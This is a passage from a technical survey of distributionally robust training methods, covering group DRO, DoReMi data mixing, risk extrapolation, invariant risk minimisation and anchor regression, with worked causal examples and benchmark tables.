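Another remedy is to discard examples from the large groups. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that this can give a low error rate in the minority even when giving the minority extra weight does not. This may be because the linear model's end point depends on which examples it has to fit. However, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer, and in its calculations weighting had a much lower error than discarding, although both balanced the errors between classes. The best weights depended on the size of the layer relative to the amount of data, and they clearly outperformed the weights that would be best with unlimited data.

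### Group labels and changes within groups

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not for test examples. Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels on the validation data to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. They report that worst-group accuracy can stay high when the groups are imperfect, but if the spurious feature is equally predictive in every group, training does not push the model to stop using it.

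The size of the smallest group limits the statistical guarantee. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) prove a bound on worst-group risk with error terms of order √(log G/n), where G is the number of groups and n is the size of the smallest one. On Waterbirds, quadrupling the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land would halve the error term for training data, but adding ten thousand photographs of landbirds would leave all the error terms unchanged.

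They also tested what happens when a group itself changes. In their version of CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in the training and validation images but all wear glasses in the test images, so no mixture of the training groups contains a blond man with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, far below the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues had found on the ordinary test set.

Hierarchical DRO, which Jo and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds a Wasserstein ball of radius ε_g around each group, so that both the group proportions and the groups themselves can shift. In practice, it moves the network's representation of each example by up to ε_g in the direction that raises the loss. Hierarchical DRO reached 72.4%. Shen and colleagues used the validation data to set the radii and the strength of the group weighting, and reached 82.8%. Much of the improvement seems to have come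 from the use of validation data, since their method still reached 77.0% with all radii at zero. Their method also trains most of the network to do well on the validation groups, whereas the older methods use that data only to compare settings.

### Unknown groups and a limited adversary

If nobody has recorded the groups, the developer can return to CVaR, but its adversary can put weight on mislabelled examples that have nothing else in common. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) instead assumes that, among examples with the same label, a simple feature such as the background or the lighting separates the groups that can shift.

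The method defines "simple" relative to a prior over weighting functions, which it fixes before seeing the data. The adversary must stay within a KL divergence of γ from that prior, which roughly limits the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Picking out 50 arbitrary images among 5,000 takes about 400 bits, but a rule such as "waterbirds on land" can take very few if the network already represents the background.

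In practice, the adversary is a small network or a single linear layer that takes each example's label and its features from the main network, and returns a weight between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the adversary simple, and the two models train in alternation. For the CVaR version, one term in the error bound for estimating the worst-case risk grows like √(γ/n)/α, so a simpler adversary also needs less data.

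The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Just Train Twice is a heuristic that trains one model, finds the examples that model gets wrong and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | No | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
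| Limited adversary (linear) | No | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

Limiting the adversary closed most of the gap between CVaR and group DRO, which suggests that the groups in these data sets are indeed simple. The limited adversary did no better than Just Train Twice on clean data. But when the researchers added random label errors to Waterbirds and CelebA, it did significantly better than both Just Train Twice and CVaR, because no simple feature picks out random errors. The examples it weighted most also included a larger share of the true minority.

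These data sets have the same groups in training and testing. On Camelyon17, where the test images come from new hospitals, the limited adversary reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 70.6% for ERM and 68.5% for group DRO. The difference from ERM is within the margin of error.

### Mixtures of text for pre-training

Developers of language models have to decide how much web text, code, fiction and so on to train on. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to set these proportions, with each source of text as a group. Raw losses would be misleading, because some text is harder to predict however good the model is. DoReMi therefore compares the model with a reference model that has already finished training:

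min over θ of max over α of Σ_i α_i [L_i(θ) − L_i(reference)]

where L_i is the average loss per token on source i and α_i is its weight. If the losses on two sources are 3.0 and 1.5 and the reference losses are 2.9 and 1.0, ordinary group DRO raises the weight of the source at 3.0. DoReMi raises the weight of the other one, where there is more left to learn.

The procedure trains a reference model with 280 million parameters, then a second model of the same size with group DRO. It discards both models and keeps the weights that group DRO gave each source, averaged over training. A model with 8 billion parameters then trains in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions. On The Pile, a collection of 22 sources, the share of web pages from Common Crawl rose from 11% to 61%, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and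 text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small models used 8% as much computation as the large one.

The assumed shift is a change in the proportions of the 22 sources, but the result is hard to interpret as protection against a worst case, because the large model predicted text from every source better, including those with much lower weights. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very random text needs few examples, and that training on the other sources improves prediction on all of them. The weights also depend on the model that produces them. When a small model of 1 billion parameters was used, a different collection of web pages gained the most weight.

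The theory about perfectly fitting networks probably matters less for large-scale pre-training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) notes that such training typically uses each piece of text only once, so the model cannot memorise everything and the mixture proportions keep their effect. But a method that adjusts the proportions directly may have to process much of the text before they settle, which takes too much compute at full scale.

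*GRAPE* (2025) applies group DRO to target tasks as well as sources. During training, it gives more weight to the tasks that improve most slowly and adjusts the proportions of text from each source to suit them. It is designed for shifts in the mix of those tasks, so the developer has to list them in advance.

### Groups in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences usually minimises the average loss over all the people who compared its answers. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead minimise the largest loss of any group, such as people from one country. They use the loss from direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to raise the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's above its value before fine-tuning.

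Here the groups can differ by concept shift, since two groups may prefer opposite answers to the same prompt. If the model had to give everyone the same answer, the worst-case solution would be a compromise. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. Their method therefore needs to know the user's group at test time, which group DRO for images does not need. Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-off groups on survey data about global opinions, but acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and lower average performance.

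In reinforcement learning, the model's own success can define the groups. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, sort training problems by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts, so problems change groups as the model improves. Group DRO then raises the weight of groups with high losses. A separate method keeps the weights equal and, within the same total budget, gives more attempts to groups where extra attempts make the training signal less noisy.

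They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 reasoning problems. The share of mathematical test problems solved within eight attempts rose by a relative 9% to 13% with the group weights and 9% to 11% with the extra attempts. The method assumes a shift towards problems that are difficult for the current model. The groups change throughout training, so the worst case is not over a fixed set of distributions, and the method is better understood as a way to order the training problems than as a guarantee about future ones.

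Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, use three specialised models to teach one smaller model mathematics, programming and instruction following. The distribution shift is a change in the mix of these three kinds of request. Their first version used the standard group DRO update and was too sensitive to noise. After a spike in the measured loss on programming, the weight on programming rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high even when it was no longer the worst subject. Their revised schedule limits the effect of noise and defines the worst subject as the one that has declined most from its own best level.

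The revised schedule scored highest on five of six benchmarks, with 26.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition compared with 23.9% for standard group DRO. The worst-case part contributed little. When Chen and colleagues switched it off and kept the rest, the competition score fell to 26.2%, but the score on one instruction-following test rose from 74.7% to 75.7%, and the average over the six benchmarks stayed at 32.9%. That comparison used a single run, but it suggests most of the improvement came from handling noise and from favouring subjects in which the small model was still learning quickly.

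## Risk extrapolation and invariant prediction

Because group DRO covers only mixtures of the training domains, it cannot remove a spurious link that has the same direction in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, conclude that minimising the largest training risk cannot discover a relation that holds everywhere. They consider the objective

min over f of max over e of [R_e(f) − r_e]

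where r_e is a fixed baseline for domain e. With all baselines at zero, this is group DRO. By their Proposition 2, the solution is a stationary point of a weighted sum Σ_e λ_e R_e(f) with non-negative weights.

In the proof, the problem becomes minimising a number M subject to R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every domain. If the risks are differentiable and the constraints meet a standard regularity condition, there are Lagrange multipliers λ_e for which Σ_e λ_e ∇R_e = 0 at the solution. The baselines r_e are constants, so they affect only the weights λ_e. When the risks are convex, the group DRO solution therefore also minimises the domain risks under some fixed weighting, but this may not hold when they are non-convex.

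### A cause, an outcome and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables:

X₁ ← noise with variance s
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance s
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ could be a patient's exposure to a pollutant, Y the resulting lung damage, and X₂ the dose of a drug that doctors prescribe in response, all measured as differences from an average. The two training hospitals have s = 10 and s = 20. A linear model predicts a₁X₁ + a₂X₂, and its mean squared error is

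R = s[(1 − a₁ − a₂)² + (1 − a₂)²] + a₂²

For any weights, this risk is at least as high at s = 20 as at s = 10, so group DRO minimises the risk at s = 20. The solution is (1/21, 20/21), with a risk of 20/21 at s = 20 and slightly less at s = 10. The causal rule (1, 0), which uses only exposure, has a risk of 20 at s = 20 and 10 at s = 10. The dose is a much better predictor in training because it follows the damage closely, while exposure leaves half of the variation in damage unexplained.

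Reweighting the two hospitals cannot change this, because any mixture behaves like a hospital with s between 10 and 20, and the best weight on X₂ therefore lies between 10/11 and 20/21. ERM on equal amounts of data from each hospital gives 15/16, so group DRO relies on the dose slightly more than ERM does. Using the variance of Y as the baseline makes s = 10 the worst case and gives 10/11.

If a new hospital with s = 20 prescribes d extra units to everyone, the causal rule's risk stays at 20, while group DRO's rises to 20/21 + (20/21)²d². Group DRO has the lower risk as long as d is below √21, or about 4.6. If instead the dose keeps its variance but is unrelated to the damage, group DRO's risk is about 75, compared with 40 for predicting the average for every patient.

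The better rule therefore depends on how far the prescribing mechanism can change. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂, however large, and changes in the noise of Y within a finite range. Under these changes, (1, 0) is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk. Methods that bound the size of the intervention can yield rules in between.

The claim that group DRO can never find the causal rule is stronger than the proposition supports. If both hospitals had the same s but doctors at one gave lower doses to sicker patients, so that X₂ = −Y + noise, group DRO would choose the causal rule (1, 0), because any weight on the dose would help at one hospital and hurt at the other. Guarding against mixtures of the training domains is enough when those domains already include the reversal that the developer fears.

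### Negative weights on domains

Risk extrapolation (REx), the method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extends group DRO by allowing negative weights. For m training domains, the minimax version (MM-REx) is

max over λ of Σ_e λ_e R_e, subject to Σ_e λ_e = 1 and λ_e ≥ λ_min
= (1 − mλ_min) max_e R_e + λ_min Σ_e R_e

With λ_min = 0, this is group DRO. With a negative λ_min, the adversary gives every domain except the worst a weight of λ_min and puts the rest on the worst one. This magnifies the differences between the training domains. If 10% of patients are over 80 in one domain and 20% in another, the objective also covers a shift to 30%.

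Some of the resulting distributions are impossible. If 10% of patients at one hospital and 30% at another are children, weights of 2 and −1 give a population with −10% children. Krueger and colleagues accept these cases and note that negative weights can make the objective non-convex even when each domain's risk is convex.

Minimising the MM-REx objective can select a model that is worse in every training domain. Suppose model A errs on 4%, 7% and 15% of patients at three hospitals, and model B on 16%, 16% and 17%. With λ_min = −1, the worst hospital has a weight of 3 and the others −1. The objective is 34% for A and 19% for B, so B is selected. This is a sensible choice if A's errors rise because it relies on a feature that is becoming less reliable, but a bad one if the third hospital just has harder cases. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the training risks alone.

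Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler, more stable and more effective. V-REx adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks:

Σ_e R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_m)

At β = 0, V-REx is ordinary training with equal weight on each domain, and as β grows it forces the risks to be equal. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object that V-REx does not follow from the extrapolation argument, and they replace the variance with the standard deviation. The mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation is the worst-case weighted risk over a chi-squared ball of domain weights, if the weights may be negative. This objective matches MM-REx when there are two domains, but with more domains the radius that makes them match depends on the model, so the two objectives can rank models differently.

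### When equal risks identify the cause

Under some conditions, equal risks across domains are enough to recover the causal relation. Krueger and colleagues assume that the inputs include all causes of Y, that domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that Y is equally hard to predict from its causes in every domain. For linear models with squared error, they prove that a predictor with equal risks must have the causal weights if, for each input, the domains include three different interventions that set it to a constant.

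In the proof, a model gives one input the wrong weight. Fixing that input at a value x makes the risk a quadratic function of x, so at most two values can give the same risk as before the intervention, and a third must give a different one. This takes three domains per input, so ten inputs would require 30. The second theorem covers non-linear relations but requires equal risks over every possible intervention on the inputs, which no data set provides.

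The hospitals in the example violate the condition on difficulty because the noise in Y differs between them. The risks at s = 10 and s = 20 are equal only if (1 − a₁ − a₂)² + (1 − a₂)² = 0, so a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 0. Requiring exactly equal risks therefore selects (0, 1), the rule that uses only the drug dose. Its risk is 1 at both hospitals and 1 + d² after a change in prescribing. If only the noise in the dose had varied between hospitals, equal risks would have required a₂ = 0 and led to the causal rule.

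Krueger and colleagues derive the same result and confirm it in simulations. In one setting where the noise in the outcome varied, the average squared error of REx's weights on the effects was 19.2, compared with 0.10 for IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues' method. Subtracting the variance of Y from each risk did not solve the problem. In the three-variable example, subtracting the noise variance s instead would give (1, 0). But the developer would have to know how much of Y's variation its causes leave unexplained, which is nearly the relation they are trying to learn.

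*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) explains this failure more generally by expanding the penalties for a model that puts a small weight b on a feature. To first order, the variance of the risks changes by −2b times the covariance, across domains, between the baseline risk and the feature's usefulness. If the feature is more useful in domains with higher baseline risk, a small weight on it therefore lowers the V-REx penalty. The drug dose is such a feature, since its usefulness and the baseline risk both double from s = 10 to s = 20. If all domains have the same baseline risk, the first-order term is zero.

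### The same best classifier in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows risks to differ and asks for something else to stay the same. A model consists of a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which makes a prediction from them. Arjovsky and colleagues minimise the total training risk subject to the constraint that one w is optimal on top of Φ in every domain:

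min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin over v of R_e(v∘Φ) for every e

For squared error and the logarithmic loss, the constraint means that the average of Y for a given value of Φ(X) is the same in all domains where that value occurs. A representation that keeps only the exposure, X₁, satisfies the constraint because the best coefficient on X₁ is 1 at both hospitals. If the representation keeps only the dose, X₂, the best coefficient is 20/21 at the first hospital and 40/41 at the second. With unlimited data, this small difference of 0.023 is enough to exclude the dose.

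Checking the constraint directly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore makes Φ the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a dummy scalar w, and penalises the slope of the risk at w = 1:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ(∂R_e(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)²]

The penalty is zero if slightly scaling all predictions up or down would not improve them in any domain. For squared error, this requires E[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y)] = 0. In the example, the condition becomes

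s[(a₁ + a₂)(a₁ + a₂ − 1) + a₂(a₂ − 1)] + a₂² = 0

The condition must hold at both s = 10 and s = 20, so the bracket and a₂² must each be zero. Then a₂ = 0 and a₁(a₁ − 1) = 0, so the only solutions are the causal rule (1, 0) and the zero rule (0, 0). Their total risks are 30 and 60, so IRM picks the causal rule.

| Rule | Weights | Risk at s = 10 | Risk at s = 20 | Risk at s = 20 with d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
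| ERM | (1/16, 15/16) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 88.8 |
| Group DRO | (1/21, 20/21) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 91.7 |
| Equal risks | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| IRM | (1, 0) | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The result depends on a strong penalty. If λ is below about 41, even the ERM rule has a lower IRMv1 objective than the causal rule. The objective is also non-convex, so training can end at a poor solution such as the zero rule.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across the training domains extends to all domains if there are roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, that is about 100 domains. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models, but expected that two domains would often be enough in practice.

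### Where invariance fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification model in which some hidden features have a fixed relation to the label, while the averages and variances of others depend on the domain. If the observed input is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training domains than domain-dependent features. With the same number or fewer domains, some predictor that uses domain-dependent features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

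An example with two such features and two hospitals shows why. Suppose the features have unit variance, and their averages for sick patients are (1, 3) at one hospital and (3, 1) at the other, with the signs reversed for healthy patients. Neither feature has a stable relation to the disease, but their sum averages 4 for sick patients at both hospitals. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same at both, so the sum satisfies IRM's invariance condition. At a hospital with averages of (−1, −3), the sum averages −4 for sick patients and suggests the wrong diagnosis. A third training hospital with averages of (1, 1) would have exposed the problem, because the sum would average 2 there.

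In the same setting, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if domain-dependent features are informative enough, a predictor based only on them can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. V-REx has a similar weakness, because a predictor that uses a suitable combination of features can also have equal risks in all training domains.

Their non-linear result does not depend on a shortage of features or domains in the same way. They construct a predictor that uses the domain-dependent features except near the training data, where it ignores them. With 100 of these features, it can match the invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs, so its IRM penalty and the variance of its risks are both close to zero. In a new domain far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the ERM predictor on nearly every input, and it misclassifies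 more than 97% of inputs if the correlations there are reversed strongly enough. This proves that neither penalty rules out such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one. A network that changes its behaviour so abruptly may be hard to reach by ordinary training.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the version of IRM with a scalar classifier, which IRMv1 approximates, can fail with only two binary inputs, a digit class and a colour. The label is 1 or −1. The digit class disagrees with it 10% of the time in every domain, and the colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. Full IRM ignores the colour, but the scalar version relies on it even more than ERM does. When the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for full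 IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the scalar version.

The scalar condition checks only the overall scale of the predictions. In the domain with 20% disagreement, the predictor that satisfies it gives 0.956 when digit and colour agree and 0.294 when they differ, while the correct averages are 0.946 and 0.385. It is too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second, and the two errors cancel. They cancel for every rate of colour disagreement, because the condition is linear in that rate and already holds at two values, so more training domains of this kind do not help. All the predictors still assign the same class to each input, so the failure affects their confidence but not their accuracy. Kamath and colleagues found a milder version of the failure in neural networks, with IRMv1 and ERM performing about equally in this setting.

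Even full IRM can select a poor predictor when several invariant predictors exist. In another of their examples, each of two features gives an invariant predictor. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while the other's loss can fall below 0.47 in the training domains and rise to almost 0.50 elsewhere. IRM minimises training risk among invariant predictors, so it picks the second in that case.

Sampling error creates a separate problem because an exact constraint almost never holds in finite data. Kamath and colleagues took three training domains for which the scalar version finds a good predictor and changed their error rates by at most half a percentage point. After the change, only the zero predictor satisfied the constraint. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, who require the constraint to hold only approximately and bound the number of examples this takes.

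*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) tries to strengthen the IRMv1 penalty by applying REx's idea to it. The paper rewrites the penalty so that it is linear in the data distribution, then maximises it over extrapolated domains. It also considers penalising the variance of the penalty between domains.

Recent work applies the same ideas to language models. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note that researchers designed these methods mainly for classifying images and tabular data, and they adapt invariance to training a language model on another model's reasoning. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses the penalties to look for directions in a language model's internal activations that represent a concept reliably across environments. Its "GroupDRO" variant penalises the gap between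 the worst and the average loss. Adding such a gap to an average loss with a weight of 1 gives group DRO, and a larger weight gives MM-REx.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built the standard test for these methods from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits from 0 to 4 and 1 for digits from 5 to 9, but they flip it at random for 25% of images. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time in every domain, while one that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

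In every mixture of the training domains, colour matches the label for between 80% and 90% of images, so colour always predicts the label better than shape does. In the test domain, colour matches the label for only 10% of images. To reach that domain, the adversary needs weights of 8 on the 80% domain and −7 on the 90% domain, since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. A colour-only model has error rates of 20% and 10% in these two domains, and the same weights correctly give its test error of 90%. The test domain is therefore a valid distribution that lies far outside the mixtures of the training domains but on the line through them, which makes it an ideal case for extrapolation.

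Krueger and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The difference between the invariant methods and group DRO is large, but the first three results depended on the test data. According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRM researchers tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test domains, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues reused IRM's settings for REx and marked the affected results in their table. When they chose settings using only the training domains, on the DomainBed benchmark collection's version of the task, V-REx reached 52.1%, ERM 52.0% and IRM 51.8%.

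Part of IRM's advantage remains without this selection. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings and found that IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM on the original task. But picking the network with the lowest IRMv1 training objective did not yield a good one. Its test loss was higher than that of a model that always predicts zero.

Results are most sensitive to when the penalty becomes strong. *Fishr* (2021) lists the original settings, chosen by a random search over 50 trials, which include a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a change in the penalty after 190 steps. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original implementation worked only if the change came after roughly 200 to 300 steps, and that no timing worked well on an extended version of the task. Adding batch normalisation,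 which rescales a network's internal activations, made the implementation work consistently on the original task. *DivIL* (2025) still used the 2019 settings, including the same penalty weight, so later results on this task can depend on how those settings were first chosen.

Krueger and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the timing of the penalty. A strong penalty at the start pushes the network towards a constant prediction before it has learned any useful features. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorised the training images, so its losses are all close to zero, and so are the variance of the risks and the IRMv1 slopes. Group weights lose their effect for the same reason. They suggest strengthening the penalty when the network begins to overfit, which a developer can detect without test data. However, they observed this pattern only on Colored MNIST.

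IRM can also fail when the colours are arranged differently. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one training domain and 40 to 60 in the other. With the original code, IRM did no better than ERM, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

Krueger and colleagues also added covariate shift to the task by varying the mix of digit classes, individual digits or shades of red and green across the training domains. Changing the mix of classes also changes the proportion of labels. Under pure covariate shift, using the whole input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM's penalty doesn't move the solution away from ERM's. REx still penalises any differences in risk between domains. V-REx did better than IRM in all three variants. In a search over 340 random settings with strong imbalance, IRM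 never beat a coin toss, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades. V-REx's advantage was therefore real, but it still depended on finding rare settings.

In their reinforcement-learning experiments, they chose the penalty settings on a pole-balancing task and then tested them unchanged on two other tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger. They gave the simulated robots extra inputs that copied part of the robot's state, multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training domains and by 3 in the test domain. REx did better than both IRM and ERM on walking and spinning, where the test shift continued the direction of the training shift.

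## Causal models and anchor regression

Negative weights, as in REx, extend an uncertainty set beyond the training domains, but they can describe populations that could not exist. A causal model extends the set in a more controlled way. It has one equation for each variable, and an intervention changes some of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. The developer states which equations can change and by how much, and the uncertainty set consists of every test distribution that a permitted change produces. Some of these distributions can be very far from the training data by any of the distances that define a ball.

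Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, illustrate this with a small linear model:

H ← noise
X ← A + H + noise
Y ← X + 2H + noise

X could again be a patient's exposure to a pollutant, Y the resulting lung damage, and H poverty, which raises both and is unrecorded. A is 1 for the half of the patients at a hospital in a polluted district and −1 for the half at a hospital in a clean one. The noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

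### Why the causal coefficient minimises the worst case

A rule that predicts bX has the error

Y − bX = (1 − b)X + 2H + noise

When b equals the causal coefficient, 1, exposure drops out of the error, so the mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5 whatever an intervention does to exposure. For any other b, an intervention that makes exposure large enough can push the error past any limit. The rule b = 1 is therefore the only linear rule whose worst-case error over all interventions on X is finite. The same argument holds for several inputs, where the causal coefficients are those in the equation for Y.

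Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that the causal function minimises the worst-case error even without strong interventions, as long as the set contains one intervention that makes the inputs independent of the hidden variables. Suppose exposure has variance V and is unrelated to poverty in one possible population. The mean squared error in that population is (1 − b)²V + 5, which is at least 5 for every rule. The causal rule has an error of 5 in every population, so no rule has a lower worst-case error. The result also holds for non-linear functions.

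The price is lower accuracy when shifts are mild. At the training hospitals, high exposure is a sign of poverty, which does further damage, so a coefficient above 1 predicts better. If exposure at a new hospital is t units above the midpoint of the two training hospitals, the mean squared error is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + (1 − b)²t²

At t = 0, this is 3 for b = 2 and 5 for the causal rule. Ordinary least squares gives b = 5/3, and the causal rule does better than that only when exposure shifts by more than 2, which is twice the shift at either training hospital.

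### Penalising differences between hospitals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore limit the size of the interventions and take the possible directions from the training data. Their method needs an anchor, a variable that influences the others but is not influenced by them, such as the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. The developer needs to know the anchor only during training.

Let r = Y − b·X be the residual, and let r_A be the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, r_A is the average residual at each hospital. Anchor regression minimises

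E[(r − r_A)²] + γE[r_A²]

The first term is the variance of the residuals within hospitals, and the second penalises hospitals where the model is wrong on average. To fit the model, the developer multiplies the hospital averages of X and Y by √γ, leaves each patient's deviation from the average unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that this objective equals a worst-case risk. In the general linear model, the anchor adds a shift MA to the equations for X, Y and H, where M is a fixed matrix. In a test domain, some other shift v takes the place of MA. The residual is then u·(ε + v), where ε is the noise and the vector u depends on b, so the risk is

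E[(u·ε)²] + (u·v)²

The uncertainty set contains every shift v for which (u·v)² ≤ γE[(u·MA)²] for all u. The squared shift in any direction is therefore at most γ times the average squared shift in that direction in training. For each u, some v in the set reaches this limit, so the worst-case risk is E[(u·ε)²] + γE[(u·MA)²], which is the anchor regression objective.

In the pollution example, the average squared shift in training is 1 and the solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). Setting γ = 5 gives b = 9/7, which minimises the worst-case error over changes in exposure of up to √5 (about 2.24). The table shows the mean squared error at a hospital midway between the training hospitals and after each of three shifts from that midpoint.

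| Rule | b | No shift | Exposure up by 1.8 | Exposure up by 5 | Poverty up by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 | 7.0 |
| γ = 1 (ordinary least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 15.8 |
| γ → ∞ (two-stage least squares) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 |

At γ = 0, the method ignores all differences between hospitals. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error. As γ grows, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, a method from econometrics that predicts X from A and then regresses Y on the predicted X. Two-stage least squares recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through X and is unrelated to H. Recovery also requires more hospitals than inputs. The guarantee for a finite γ requires none of these conditions.

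The developer still has to choose γ. If all the variables are normally distributed, anchor regression minimises a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor, and γ determines which quantile. Setting γ = 3.84 gives the 95% quantile, while ordinary least squares corresponds to the 68% quantile.

### Shifts in a new direction

In the last column of the table, the new hospital's patients are poorer, whereas the training hospitals differed from each other only in pollution. The ranking of the rules reverses, and a higher γ now increases the error. P(Y|X) has changed, since patients with the same exposure now have more lung damage. The causal rule is the worst of the four because it does not use exposure as a sign of poverty.

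Anchor regression can protect against this shift if the training data contain it. Suppose the two hospitals had differed in poverty instead, so that A appeared in the equation for H. The solution would then be b = (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ). As γ grows, b rises from 2 towards 3, further from the causal coefficient of 1. If poverty shifted by t, the error would be about 4.0 + 0.08t² for anchor regression with γ = 5, and 5 + 4t² for the causal rule. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same pattern in an example with a shifting hidden variable, where the causal coefficient does worse than both ordinary least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

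Christiansen and colleagues prove in general that if the real interventions on the inputs all lie within the stated set, the minimax rule's worst case over them is no higher than the causal rule's, but that it can be higher if some lie outside. It is higher for γ = 5 when exposure rises by 5.

### Rare shifts

The anchor regression set depends on the average squared shift, so a large but rare shift enlarges it only slightly. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the training data, the first input shifts up or down by 1, and in the other 10%, the second input shifts up or down by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 for the first input and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for the second. Covering a shift of 3 therefore requires γ to be at least 3²/0.9 = 10. But with γ = 10, the set also includes shifts of 3 in the first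 input, which never shifted by more than 1 in training.

Londschien replaces the average in the penalty with a CVaR:

Σ_e w_e σ_e² + γ CVaR_α(μ_e²)

where w_e is the share of the data from environment e, and μ_e and σ_e² are the mean and variance of its residuals. With α = 0.1, the adversary can put all its weight on the rare 10%, so γ = 1 is enough to cover the shift of 3. The set is now a diamond that extends to 1 along the first input and 3 along the second.

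In this example, Y is the sum of two hidden variables and noise, and each input is one of the hidden variables plus a shift and its own noise. The noise in Y has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones. The mean squared errors are as follows.

| Method | Common environments | Rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
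| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Group DRO | 3.21 | 3.21 |

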